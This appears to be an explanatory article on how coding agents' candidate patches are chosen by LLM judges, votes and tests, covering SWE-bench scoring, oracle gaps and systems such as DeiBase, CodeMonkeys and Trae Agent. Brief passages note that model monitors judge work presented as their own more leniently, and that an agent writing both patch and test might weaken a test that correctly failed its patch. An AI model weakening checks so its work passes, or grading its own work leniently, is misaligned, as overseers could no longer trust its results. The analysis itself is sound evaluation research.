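# Using a separate language model to compare, choose and critique code patches

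## Choosing between several patches for the same bug

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a code base, edits files and runs commands until it has a fix for a reported problem. The fix is a patch, a proposed set of edits. Running the agent several times on the same problem often produces different patches, and one of them has to be chosen. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, treats this choice as a separate phase from writing the patches and testing them. A selector is any procedure that makes the choice. It may run tests, count votes among the patches, or hand them to a judge, meaning a language model instance that did not write them in the same session.

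### Two patches and a verdict

Suppose a small Python library has a function that turns a line of text into a list of tags:

```python
def split_tags(text):
    return text.split(",")
```

A user reports: "Tags keep the spaces around them. `split_tags("red, blue")` returns `["red", " blue"]`, and I expected `["red", "blue"]`." Two runs of an agent propose two replacements for the second line:

```python
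# Patch A
return [tag.strip() for tag in text.split(",")]

# Patch B
return text.replace(", ", ",").split(",")
```

Both patches give the right answer for the user's example. Patch A trims whitespace from both ends of every tag. Patch B only deletes one space after each comma, so `"red ,blue"` still produces a tag with a space at the end. Patch B therefore doesn't do everything the user asked for in the first sentence of the bug report.

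The judge receives the report, the existing function and both patches. A good reply chooses Patch A and explains that Patch B fails when a space comes before the comma or two come after it. The reply can also criticise Patch A, for example because `strip()` also removes tabs and line breaks, which nobody asked for, and because the patch adds no test. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) define a model judge in terms of the same outputs: a result, an optional explanation and optional feedback for improving the work.

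Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use a prompt that contains the issue, cut to 2,000 characters, and two patches, cut to 8,000 characters each. Before choosing, the model must write a one-sentence hypothesis about the bug, list what each patch changes, and state whether those changes fit the hypothesis and whether they affect unrelated inputs. It then answers A, B or TIE, with a confidence from 1 to 5 and one sentence of reasoning. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, instead gave their reviewer the whole repository and a command line so that it could write and run its own tests, but showed it only one patch at a time.

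### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

To tell whether a judge chose well, researchers need to know which patches are correct. Much of the research checks this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects on GitHub. Developers had already fixed each issue and written tests for the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else.

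The agent sees the issue and the code base but neither group of tests, so these are called hidden tests. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes all of them. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that causes a regression and a run that yields no valid patch count equally as failures. The resolve rate is the share of issues whose submitted patch passes all the tests.

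*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) contrasts SWE-bench, which withholds the tests that expose the bug, with Defects4J, an older Java benchmark that supplies them. Developers who receive a bug report seldom have such a test, so SWE-bench is closer to ordinary work. Withholding the tests also makes selection a real problem, because a selector that had the FAIL_TO_PASS tests could simply run them.

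The tests that serve as the answer key sometimes reject correct patches and sometimes accept wrong ones. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 issues for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% of the issues. One that remained concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy that crashed on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`. The test added by SymPy's developers checks that same input. The screeners gave the test the best possible mark because it would not reject a valid fix. But a patch that handled this one expression as a special case would also pass. Such a patch is plausible but wrong, like Patch B above if its library's tests tried only `"red, blue"`.

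Later work showed that benchmark tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these issues. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a sound fix that uses another name fails, and no judge could predict this from the issue. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some official fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. These problems probably affect research on selection less than claims about how good a model is, since two selectors working on the same pool face the same faulty tests. However, a judge that has memorized the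 official fix has an advantage it would not have with a new bug.

### Why repeated attempts solve different issues

A language model usually picks each token, or word fragment, partly at random. In an agent, the resulting differences accumulate because each command's output feeds into the next step. If the agent opens a different file early in one run, it may form a different theory of the bug. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs on the same issue often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Runs still differed with sampling randomness turned off, because rounding and the batching of requests on the server introduce small differences.

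Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of issues on average in a single attempt. Across five attempts, at least one succeeded on 76.2% of issues, and all five succeeded on 49.1%. A selector can therefore make a difference only on the roughly 27% of issues where the five patches include both passing and failing ones. Pools that mix patches from different agents cover even more issues. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that different systems together resolved 443 of the 500 issues, compared with 396 for the best single system.

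### The ceiling, and how much of it a selector reaches

Oracle best-of-k is the share of issues for which at least one of k candidate patches is correct. It is the score of an imaginary selector, the "oracle", that always picks a correct patch when there is one, so no method that picks one of the k patches unchanged can score higher.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues express the oracle rate in terms of q, the probability that one attempt solves a given issue. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and averaging this over all issues gives the oracle rate. An issue with q = 0.3 has an 83% chance of at least one correct patch among five. If q = 0, the chance stays at zero however many times the agent tries, so the oracle rate levels off at the share of issues the agent can solve at all.

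Oracle-gap recovery measures how far a real selector gets towards that ceiling:

**recovery = (system − single attempt) / (oracle − single attempt)**

Suppose that, out of 100 issues, a single attempt solves 60, the pools of candidates contain a correct patch for 80, and the system solves 70 after selection. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves, is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half. Of the 30 unsolved issues, 20 had no correct candidate, so a better selector would not have helped. The other 10 had a correct patch in the pool, but the selector chose an incorrect one.

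The share of the possible gain that selection recovers depends on which score counts as the "single attempt". *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) drew one patch per issue from each of three models and used a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among them. The three models averaged 76.1%, selection reached 78.2%, and perfect selection would have reached 84.4%. Measured from the average, selection recovered 2.1 of a possible 8.3 points, or about 25%. But a user who could run only one of the three would presumably run the best, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% alone. Measured from that score, the gain is 1.4 points and the share recovered is about 18%. That gain is also smaller than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs of the same agent, where the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

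Recovery is negative when the selector does worse than a single attempt. It also doesn't show how much improvement was possible, since closing one point of a two-point gap and ten points of a twenty-point gap both give 50%.

### Scoring one, comparing two, ranking many

He and colleagues distinguish three formats for judging. In pointwise judging, the model gives a single patch a score or a verdict. In pairwise judging, it compares two patches and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks three or more patches or picks the best one.

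For a pool of eight patches, pointwise judging takes eight calls, which can all run at once. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders, a common precaution against position bias (favouring a patch because of where it appears in the prompt). Listwise judging can take a single call, but with a very long prompt.

Jiang and colleagues describe calibration as a weakness of pointwise judging. The judge scores each patch separately, so it needs a stable absolute scale on which an 8 for one patch means the same as an 8 for another. It might well give both tag patches a 9, since each looks sensible alone and handles the reported example, and the tie would leave no way to choose between them. When the judge sees the patches side by side, the difference between `strip()` and `replace(", ", ",")` is hard to miss. Pairwise judging needs no scale, but it needs a rule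 for choosing a winner from many comparisons, because A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. Some systems combine features of both methods. The survey describes one, RTV, that runs knockout rounds in small groups so that the model never has to rank the whole pool.

### What "independent" can mean

A judge is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patches. People who call a judge independent may mean that it works in a fresh context, that it cannot see the writer's reasoning, or that it is a different model. A judge can have any one of these properties without the others, and each still leaves it sharing something with the writer.

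In a fresh context, a model reviewing its own patch doesn't see the conversation that produced it, so the patch no longer appears as the model's earlier reply. This matters because models acting as monitors are more lenient toward work that appears to be theirs. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studies this by asking models to score a patch's correctness from 1 to 10, with the patch presented either neutrally or as the model's previous turn. But the model has the same weights and training in a fresh session, so any gaps in its knowledge remain.

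It is unclear how much reviewing in a new session helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had models look for them, one document at a time. Reviewers in a new session scored 28.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that rises with errors found and falls with false reports, while those in the original conversation scored 27.1. The difference could easily be due to chance. The study was small and had one author, and the two groups also differed in whether they saw the original request.

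A judge in a new session can still see the patch author's reasoning unless the system hides it. Agents tend to finish with a message explaining why the patch works, and a system may pass that message to the judge. Shen and colleagues withheld the agent's messages and presented the patch as an anonymous commit. The judge then has to form its own view of the bug, but it still reads the same issue text as the author, so a misleading sentence there can mislead both.

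Using a different model as the judge changes the weights and, to some degree, the training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from one model family are not independent checks but "two samples from the same prior", because they share an architecture, training data and a reward signal. Suppose the author's own check and the judge's check each miss 20% of wrong patches. Together they would miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated, but still 20% if they missed exactly the same patches.

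Song offers some evidence that real models fall between those extremes. Two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37–46%. Less overlap did not always mean better review. On the ten programs, a fresh session of the model that had written them scored 40.7, while GPT-5.4, from another developer, scored 37.2. Song did not test that difference for significance.

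Different models can also prefer the same solutions. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), which used short programming exercises rather than patches, Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's solution more than 63% of the time. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of the code, Claude picked that solution in 84% of cases. Using a different judge would therefore remove only part of the preference for Claude's solutions.

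None of these arrangements adds evidence about what the code does when it runs. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a patch for Django, a Python web framework, that was supposed to make a check accept only True and False. Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the check also accepted 1. A small Llama model that saw only the issue and the patch voted five times and approved the patch every time. It would probably have approved it in further fresh sessions too.

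### Best in the pool, or good enough to merge

The Django reviewer was deciding whether one patch was acceptable, not choosing between several. Suppose the tag pool held only Patch B and a third patch that changed nothing. A judge asked for the better one would correctly name Patch B, but the bug would remain. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that selection after testing finds the most promising candidate but does not guarantee a correct one. A reviewer that decides whether a patch is merged into the shared code base therefore has to be able to reject every patch in the pool.

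Shen and colleagues define two error rates for a model that reviews patches. False success is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts, and false alarm is the share of correct patches that it rejects. Either rate is easy to bring to zero if the other is allowed to rise. For example, a reviewer that accepts every patch has no false alarms but a false success rate of 100%.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong. It accepts 10 of the wrong patches, a false success rate of 25%, and rejects 6 of the correct ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 64 patches it accepts, 10 are wrong, or about one in six. If a worse agent writes the patches and 80 in every 100 are wrong, a reviewer with the same error rates accepts 20 wrong patches and 18 correct ones, so more than half of the patches it accepts are wrong.

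A judge's error rates when accepting or rejecting individual patches don't show how well it can choose the best patch from a pool. A judge that scores every patch three points too high would be very poor at deciding which patches to accept, but it could still rank them perfectly. Conversely, a judge with respectable error rates may accept four patches out of five without indicating which of the four is best.

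The Django case shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. When the researchers gave the same small model the patch and a list of warning signs, including a note that the check might behave oddly for 0 and 1, it correctly rejected the patch. With warning lists of this kind, it also rejected 75.5% of the acceptable patches in the study's main set.

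## The DEI review committee of 2024: scoring each patch and taking the highest

In August 2024, researchers at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University described a judge that scores each patch in the pool separately and submits the one with the highest score. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls the general approach DEI and the implementation DeiBase. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from SWE-bench, where their best committee resolved 55.0% and took first place. *EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 62% on the same benchmark for a single attempt with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and no selection. DEI is still worth studying because its creators published the prompt, sample verdicts, results for every pool size and an analysis of the judge's mistakes.

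### From four inputs to one number

The judge, GPT-4o, reads code but doesn't run it. For each patch it receives the issue, some relevant snippets from the code base, and the changed code before and after the patch. Zhang and colleagues show the two versions separately because they think a patch file, which switches back and forth between old and new code, is harder for a model to read. A whole repository often would not fit in the prompt, so Moatless Tools, an open-source coding agent, picks the snippets. It bases its choice on the issue alone, so if a patch breaks a function elsewhere, the judge may never see that function.

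Before giving a score, the judge writes five explanations in a fixed order:

1. what the issue is and what problem it causes
2. why each snippet is relevant
3. whether the patch changes the faulty part of the code
4. whether and how the patch fixes the issue
5. whether the patch conflicts with the other snippets

The prompt instructs the judge to refer to its earlier explanations as it writes the later ones. The judge then scores the patch from 1 to 10 using a rubric. The score comes last so that it can draw on the analysis before it, since a model generates text in sequence.

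The prompt printed in the conference version (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) differs slightly from this description. The model gives six explanations in a different order and a score from 0 to 10. A patch to the wrong function gets 0. A patch loses one point for each contradiction with a snippet and two for introducing new problems. An invalid patch, or one with "something wrong with it", gets −1. Oddly, the rubric doesn't specifically deduct points for a patch that changes the right function but leaves the bug in place.

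Two sample verdicts show that a score and its explanation can be only loosely connected. In one issue, Django raised an error when filtering records by an object that had a field called `filterable`. A wrong patch replaced the error with a warning. The judge wrote that this sidestepped the problem and gave the patch 4, against 9 for the correct one. The other issue was about how SymPy prints square brackets. The judge gave the wrong patch 2 and the correct one 9, but its explanation gives little reason for the gap. It wrote that the wrong patch "can fix the issue", mainly criticized a leftover line that would never run, and then produced gibberish just before the score.

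### Averaging ten scores

Zhang and colleagues sample the judge at a temperature of 1.2, which makes its output quite random, so the same patch can get a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next. DeiBase therefore usually collects ten scores per patch, called votes in the paper, and averages them. Averaging also makes exact ties less common.

Averaging a judge's scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose the scores average 7 for a correct patch and 6 for a wrong one, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. With one score per patch, the correct patch scores higher about 64% of the time. With ten scores per patch, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2/√10, or about 0.63, and the correct patch scores higher about 87% of the time. But if the judge misreads the bug, so that its scores average 7 for the wrong patch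 and 6 for the correct one, averaging ten scores makes it choose the wrong patch about 87% of the time.

In the experiments, more votes generally helped. A single vote did much better than random choice in three of four settings, and three votes were enough to beat random choice in the fourth.

All of this is pointwise judging. DeiBase never puts two patches in the same prompt, and the only comparison is between their average scores.

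### Ten agents, and ten runs of one agent

Zhang and colleagues distinguish diversity between agents, which differ in tools, prompts and sometimes models, from diversity between runs of one agent. They studied diversity between agents by taking one patch per issue from each of ten agents on the leaderboard. They studied diversity between runs by running three open-source agents (Agentless, Aider and Moatless) ten times each. The table shows the share of issues resolved in each pool. Recovery is measured relative to choosing at random among the ten patches.

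| Pool | Random choice | DeiBase | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 26.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 33% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 39% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 18% |
| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 54% |

A committee of four open-source agents scored 34.3%, but in their conclusion Zhang and colleagues give that figure as the committee's score for the ten-agent pool.

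DeiBase improved on random choice in every pool. Its recovery on the mixed pool falls from 33% to about 22% when measured from AutoCodeRover, the best of the ten agents, which resolved 30.6% alone. The high figure for Moatless is also due in large part to its low starting point, since DeiBase reached roughly 25% to 26% with all three single-agent pools. The Moatless entry on the leaderboard, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 26.6% without DeiBase.

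The ten agents together solved far more issues than ten runs of any one agent, and the conference version gives some reasons. Of the four open-source agents, only Moatless searched the code by similarity of meaning, and only Moatless found the right file for one SymPy issue. Only OpenDevin tried to reproduce each bug before fixing it, and it solved 13 issues that the other three missed. A classifier that picked one of these four agents from the issue text alone did about as well as picking at random. The useful information was in the patches, so the choice had to come after the agents had written them.

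Zhang and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, it is better to use different agents than to rerun one. The oracle figures support this, though the ten agents were also stronger on average than the agents in the rerun pools. The evidence that using different agents makes the correct patch easier to recognise is weaker. They write that DeiBase helps more when the patches come from different agents, but it gained 9.1 points on the ten-agent pool and 10.3 on the Moatless runs. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), which used a different selector, also reports recovering a smaller share of the possible gain from a pool of several systems than from its own patches.

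### Are the explanations necessary?

To test the explanations, Zhang and colleagues removed the request for them from the prompt and ran the selection again. The resolve rate fell in all four settings.

| Pool | With explanations | Without | Difference in issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 34.6% | 32.3% | 7 |
| Agentless runs | 26.0% | 23.0% | 9 |
| Aider runs | 24.6% | 23.3% | 4 |
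| Moatless runs | 25.6% | 25.3% | 1 |

The paper concludes that the explanations are necessary, but with 300 issues per setting, these differences are too small to settle whether they are. The right test uses only the issues where the two prompts led to different outcomes, and the paper reports only totals. The nine-issue lead for Agentless would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the outcomes differed on at most 17 issues, for example with 13 in favour of explanations and 4 against. The seven-issue lead for the open-source agents would be significant only if the outcomes differed on at most nine. Leads of four issues and one issue can't be significant however the outcomes were distributed. The Moatless difference is also smaller than the two-issue gap between the paper's two scores for DeiBase with explanations on the Moatless runs, 26.3% and 25.6%.

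The explanations probably helped a little, since all four differences favour them. If explanations made no difference, that would happen about one time in sixteen, assuming the settings were independent. They aren't quite independent, because all four use the same issues. But "necessary" is too strong, because DeiBase beat random choice in every pool without explanations. It kept about 70% of its gain with the open-source agents and nearly all of it with Moatless, though only about half with Agentless and Aider.

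The experiment also can't show whether these particular explanations mattered or whether any reasoning before the score would have worked as well. Later experiments on required explanations address this question more directly.

### Why the gains level off

With five of the ten agents in the pool, DeiBase resolved 35.0% of issues. Adding the other five raised the oracle rate from 48.3% to 54.3%, or 18 more issues, but DeiBase's own rate rose only to 35.7%, a net gain of two issues.

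Part of the reason is that the judge picks the patch with the highest score, and each extra wrong patch is another chance for a wrong one to score highest. Suppose correct patches score one standard deviation higher than wrong ones on average. A single correct patch then outscores one wrong patch about 76% of the time, all of four wrong patches about 49% of the time, and all of nine only about 34% of the time, even though the judge scores each patch just as accurately in the larger pool. The issues that a larger pool adds to the oracle rate tend to have only one or two correct patches among many wrong ones.

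Later systems show a similar pattern. Mao and colleagues extended DeiBase with a judge that could also write tests, and used it on patches by the model Kimi-K2 for SWE-bench Verified. Going from four patches to eight raised the oracle rate by 2.4 points but the selected score by only 1.0. Selectors that rely on running tests instead of a judge can have the same problem. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes one whose score rose from 33.6% to 40.0% as the pool grew from 20 patches to 160, and then only to 41.0% with 500.

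Adding weaker agents can even lower the score. When He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added two weaker agents to a pool of four in *TestGRAD*, the oracle rate rose from 87.0% to 88.0%, but their test-based selector's score fell from 84.2% to 83.4%.

### "Great code reviewers"

Zhang and colleagues write that their results suggest "LLMs are great code reviewers". The ten-agent pool had at least one correct patch for 163 issues, and DeiBase chose a correct one for 107 of them. All ten patches were correct for 14 of those issues, so the choice mattered only for the other 149. DeiBase got 62% of these right, compared with 44% for a random choice. It can tell good patches from bad, but "great" is too strong for a reviewer that got more than a third of these issues wrong.

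In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues examined by hand 20 of the 35 failures of the committee of four open-source agents, looking at one overrated wrong patch and one underrated correct patch in each. With the wrong patches, the judge's most common mistake was in explaining whether the patch fixed the issue, which happened in 10 cases. With the correct patches, the judge made a mistake in 15 cases when checking for conflicts, typically by reporting a conflict that didn't exist. Under the rubric, this lowers a correct patch's score by at least one point. Because the judge sees each patch alone, it may mark one patch down for a supposed conflict and overlook the same thing in another.

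DeiBase's criticism may have some value even when its ranking is wrong. Zhang and colleagues took ten issues that Agentless had failed to solve and gave Agentless DeiBase's comments for up to five rounds. Agentless then solved five of the issues. However, they don't report giving Agentless five more tries without the comments, which might also have solved some of them.

DeiBase's advantage also shrank when other researchers tried it with newer models. *Trae Agent* (2025), from a ByteDance team with a competing system, tested it on SWE-bench Verified with three patches per issue and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. When Claude also wrote the patches, DeiBase scored 62.3%, against 61.3% for random choice and 70.0% for the oracle. When three different models each wrote one patch, it scored 55.9%, slightly below random choice at 56.3% and well below the oracle at 73.4%. The ByteDance team had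 less reason to tune DeiBase than its own system, so these figures may understate what the method can do.

In *TestGRAD*, He and colleagues tried another judge that scored patches without running them. The best agent in the pool resolved 79.2% of tasks on its own. With three different models as the judge, the chosen patches resolved between 78.6% and 79.2%, so the judge never beat using the best agent alone.

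In the ten-agent pool, 137 of the 300 issues had no correct patch, but DeiBase still submitted a patch for each of them. The selection scores don't show how often DeiBase rated every patch for an issue low enough to justify rejecting them all.

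## CodeMonkeys, Trae Agent and PatchFusion: a judge beside tests and votes

DeiBase relied only on a judge's reading of the code. A selector can also look for patches that agree with each other, and run every patch in the pool to see what it does.

### Submitting the most common patch

The simplest way to use agreement is a vote in which each patch counts equally and the most common one is chosen. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of vote on 40 patches that GPT-4o wrote for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite.

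Two patches seldom match character for character, so Agentless normalises them before voting. It parses the code before and after each patch into a syntax tree, which records a program's structure but not its layout. It then writes both trees out in a standard format, without comments or docstrings, and compares the two versions. Agentless groups patches that produce the same difference and chooses a patch from the largest group.

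This removes differences in layout but not in wording. In the tag function example, Patch A was `[tag.strip() for tag in text.split(",")]`. Another run might write `list(map(str.strip, text.split(",")))`, which does the same thing but would count as a different answer. Suppose 16 of 40 patches are correct but written in four ways, with four copies of each, and six are identical copies of the faulty Patch B. Patch B wins the vote, although there are more correct patches.

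*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a related problem in a production system. Some of the system's patches included a new test and others didn't. Test code varies more than fix code, so the patches with tests split into small groups and lost to the patches without them. One remedy was to group the patches by the fix alone and then prefer a patch that included a test.

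Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong. All the runs use the same issue description, often with the same model, so a misleading sentence can lead most of them to the same mistake. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each run has a 40% chance of finding the correct one. A vote among five runs is right about 32% of the time, and a vote among 41 runs only about 10% of the time, both worse than a single attempt. Voting works better when the mistakes differ, because the correct patch can win with far fewer than half the votes.

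With voting alone, Agentless fixed 77 issues, although at least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 issues. Adding more than 40 patches hardly helped, because the new ones could rarely change which group was largest.

### Filtering the pool with tests

Agentless therefore uses tests to remove patches before the vote. It starts with regression tests, which are the repository's existing tests that pass on the old code. GPT-4o removes any that a correct fix might cause to fail, and Agentless keeps the patches that fail the fewest of the remaining tests.

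Regression tests can show that a patch broke something, but not that it fixed the bug. To check the fix, Agentless needs a reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. The project's developers haven't written one yet, so GPT-4o writes 40 versions from the issue text. Agentless discards any that don't detect the bug in the old code and uses the most common of the rest.

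Regression tests raised the number of fixed issues from 77 to 81, and reproduction tests raised it to 96, even though most of the reproduction tests were faulty. Agentless obtained a reproduction test for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed with the developers' own fix.

This is partly because many faulty tests do no harm. If a test rejects every patch, Agentless ignores it and uses the regression results alone. A faulty test makes the outcome worse only if it rejects the correct patches and accepts a wrong one.

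### When a test accepts everything, or the wrong thing

A model asked to test `split_tags` would probably start with the user's example and check that `"red, blue"` gives `["red", "blue"]`. Patches A and B both pass this test, so it doesn't help choose between them.

Such tests are common. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests and tried them on patches for SWE-bench Verified. They also examined tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Agentless. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed even on the old code, and many others failed on the official fix because the tests had errors.

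A test can also be wrong because its author misread the issue. Suppose the model writes a test based on the assumption that only one space after a comma is part of the separator and any further spaces belong to the tag. The test might then check that `"red,  blue"`, with two spaces, gives `["red", " blue"]`. Patch B passes this test and Patch A fails it. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if it passes wrong patches and fails correct ones. They found few toxic tests overall, but for a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were toxic.

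Misreadings are a particular risk when the same run writes both the patch and the test. In CodeMonkeys, a system from Stanford and Oxford, each run drafts a test, then writes a patch, and may revise the test as it goes. The model can repair a broken test this way, but it could also weaken a test that correctly failed its patch.

Researchers can use *SWEPatchTest* (2026) to measure how often a set of tests rejects correct patches and how often it accepts incorrect ones. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

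### R2E-Gym: running tests and reading, alone and combined

Jain and colleagues also compared tests with a model that judged patches without running code. Their agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one succeeded on 64.4% of issues.

One selector ran the model-written tests and the repository's regression tests and reached 43.7%. The other, a smaller model trained to read one attempt at a time and predict whether its patch was correct, reached 42.8%. The two combined reached 51.0%. The tests recovered 31% of the possible gain over the single attempt, the trained model 28%, and the combination 55%.

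The combination works well because each method covers a weakness of the other. Counting passed tests leaves many patches tied, while the reader's score, a probability, rarely does. The combined selector keeps only the patches that the reader scores highest, removes those that do worse on the regression tests, and ranks the rest by how many model-written tests they pass, using the reader's score to break ties. Without the initial cut, the result fell to 49.8%, probably because more wrong patches remained that could rank highly through toxic tests.

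Adding tests can also help more than adding patches. Increasing the number of patch attempts from 16 to 21 raised the combined score from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs are usually much cheaper.

The reader's input included the patch and the agent's whole run, with its thoughts, its commands and their output, although Jain and colleagues call the reader "execution-free". A version they trained on the patch alone scored 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the full version. They conclude that the reader relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, and they show that in a run whose patch was wrong, its attention was highest on phrases such as "Great! The fix works". But a version without the thoughts still scored 41.4%, so most of the useful information outside the patch was probably in the commands and their output, which may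 include the results of the agent's own tests.

### CodeMonkeys: writing tests after seeing the patches

CodeMonkeys, released in January 2025, uses tests twice. For each issue, ten runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produce a patch and a test script. The system runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts, breaking ties in favor of the shorter patch.

A separate run of the same model then chooses among the three patches. It receives the issue, the patches, the files they edit and one of the earlier scripts. It first writes a new test to distinguish between the patches. It then receives the test's output for each patch and for the old code, and either writes another test or makes its choice. It has up to ten turns.

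The model can see the patches when it writes these tests, so it can choose inputs that are likely to show how they differ. For the tag function, it might try `"red ,blue"`. Patch A returns `["red", "blue"]` and Patch B returns `["red ", "blue"]`. The model still has to decide which result the user wanted, but this is easier than noticing the difference by reading `strip()` and `replace(", ", ",")`.

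*CodeMonkeys* compares several ways of selecting from the same ten patches on SWE-bench Verified. Recovery here is relative to random choice.

| Selection method | Resolved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 0% |
| Model reads all ten patches | 52.0% | 26% |
| Patch that passes the most test scripts | 53.0% | 30% |
| Model reads the top three from the test vote | 55.6% | 41% |
| Model writes further tests for the top three | 57.4% | 48% |
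| Oracle | 69.8% | 100% |

As in R2E-Gym, having a model read the patches worked about as well as testing them, and combining the two worked better. Narrowing the pool to three patches before the model read them raised the number of issues solved by 18. Letting the model write further tests added another nine, a small enough gain that much of it could be due to chance.

The whole experiment cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per issue. Only $132 of this, or 26 cents per issue, went to the final selection. The vote also depends on the test scripts, whose first drafts cost $440, but CodeMonkeys would need most of those scripts anyway because it uses them to improve each patch.

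CodeMonkeys also chose among patches from five systems, its own and the four then at the top of the leaderboard. It resolved 66.2% of issues, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five, 60.9% for random choice and 80.8% for the oracle. That is 27% of the possible gain over random choice and 19% of the possible gain over the best system. With only five patches, CodeMonkeys skipped the test vote and gave them all to the final run, which may be one reason it recovered less of the gain. It also never ran the repositories' existing tests, which the paper lists as a possible improvement.

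### Augment's judge and the problem of long prompts

The coding company Augment took a simpler approach in March 2025. Its *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025) describes a judge that receives the issue and a list of patches and picks the "majority vote" solution. The model in effect does the grouping that Agentless does with syntax trees, and in principle it can recognise two differently written patches as the same fix.

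With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the patches and OpenAI's o1 judging them, the system resolved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Augment found that giving the judge information beyond the issue and the patches didn't help, and that o1 chose better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by "a couple percent".

ByteDance's Trae team tried this judge with o1, after using regression tests to remove some of the patches. *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) reports that the judge did better than a single attempt, and did best with five or six patches. It did worse with eight or nine than with three or four, even though the oracle rate kept rising. All the patches go into a single prompt, so a larger pool gives the judge more text to read and more small differences to track.

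### Trae Agent: a smaller pool and a judge with tools

Trae Agent, the team's replacement, first removes duplicates. It strips spaces, line breaks and comments from each patch and keeps one copy of any patches that then match. Agentless would count those copies as votes. Gao and Tian removed them because repeated patches lengthen the prompt and may bias the judge towards the repeated answer. Their May 2025 version instead began by provisionally choosing the largest group of identical patches, and a judge with tools checked that choice. If the judge was unsure, the system removed the duplicates and started a new round of selection.

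Next, Trae Agent runs regression tests and discards every patch that fails one, unless all of them fail. *Trae Agent* gives the results of this step for 20,000 patches:

| | Passed the regression tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 10,424 | 737 |
| Wrong patches | 6,608 | 2,231 |

The tests discard 6.6% of the correct patches. The paper gives the rate as 3.69% and calls it low, but that figure is a share of all patches. The tests also let through 75% of the wrong patches, so the judge still has to rule out most of them.

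Filtering patches with tests can also discard every correct patch for an issue. When three models took turns writing the patches, the share of issues with no correct patch rose from 19.8% before the tests to 24.6% after them, an increase of about 24 of the 500 issues. The share of issues where every remaining patch was correct, so that the judge couldn't choose a wrong one, also rose, from 24.2% to 37.4%.

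The judge, called the selector agent, can search the repository, run commands, and write and run its own tests for up to 30 rounds. Trae Agent runs the judge as many times as there are candidate patches and submits the patch the judge chose in most runs. If the judge chooses the same patch throughout the first half of the runs, Trae Agent skips the rest. Like DeiBase's repeated scores, these votes can correct an occasional mistake but not a systematic one.

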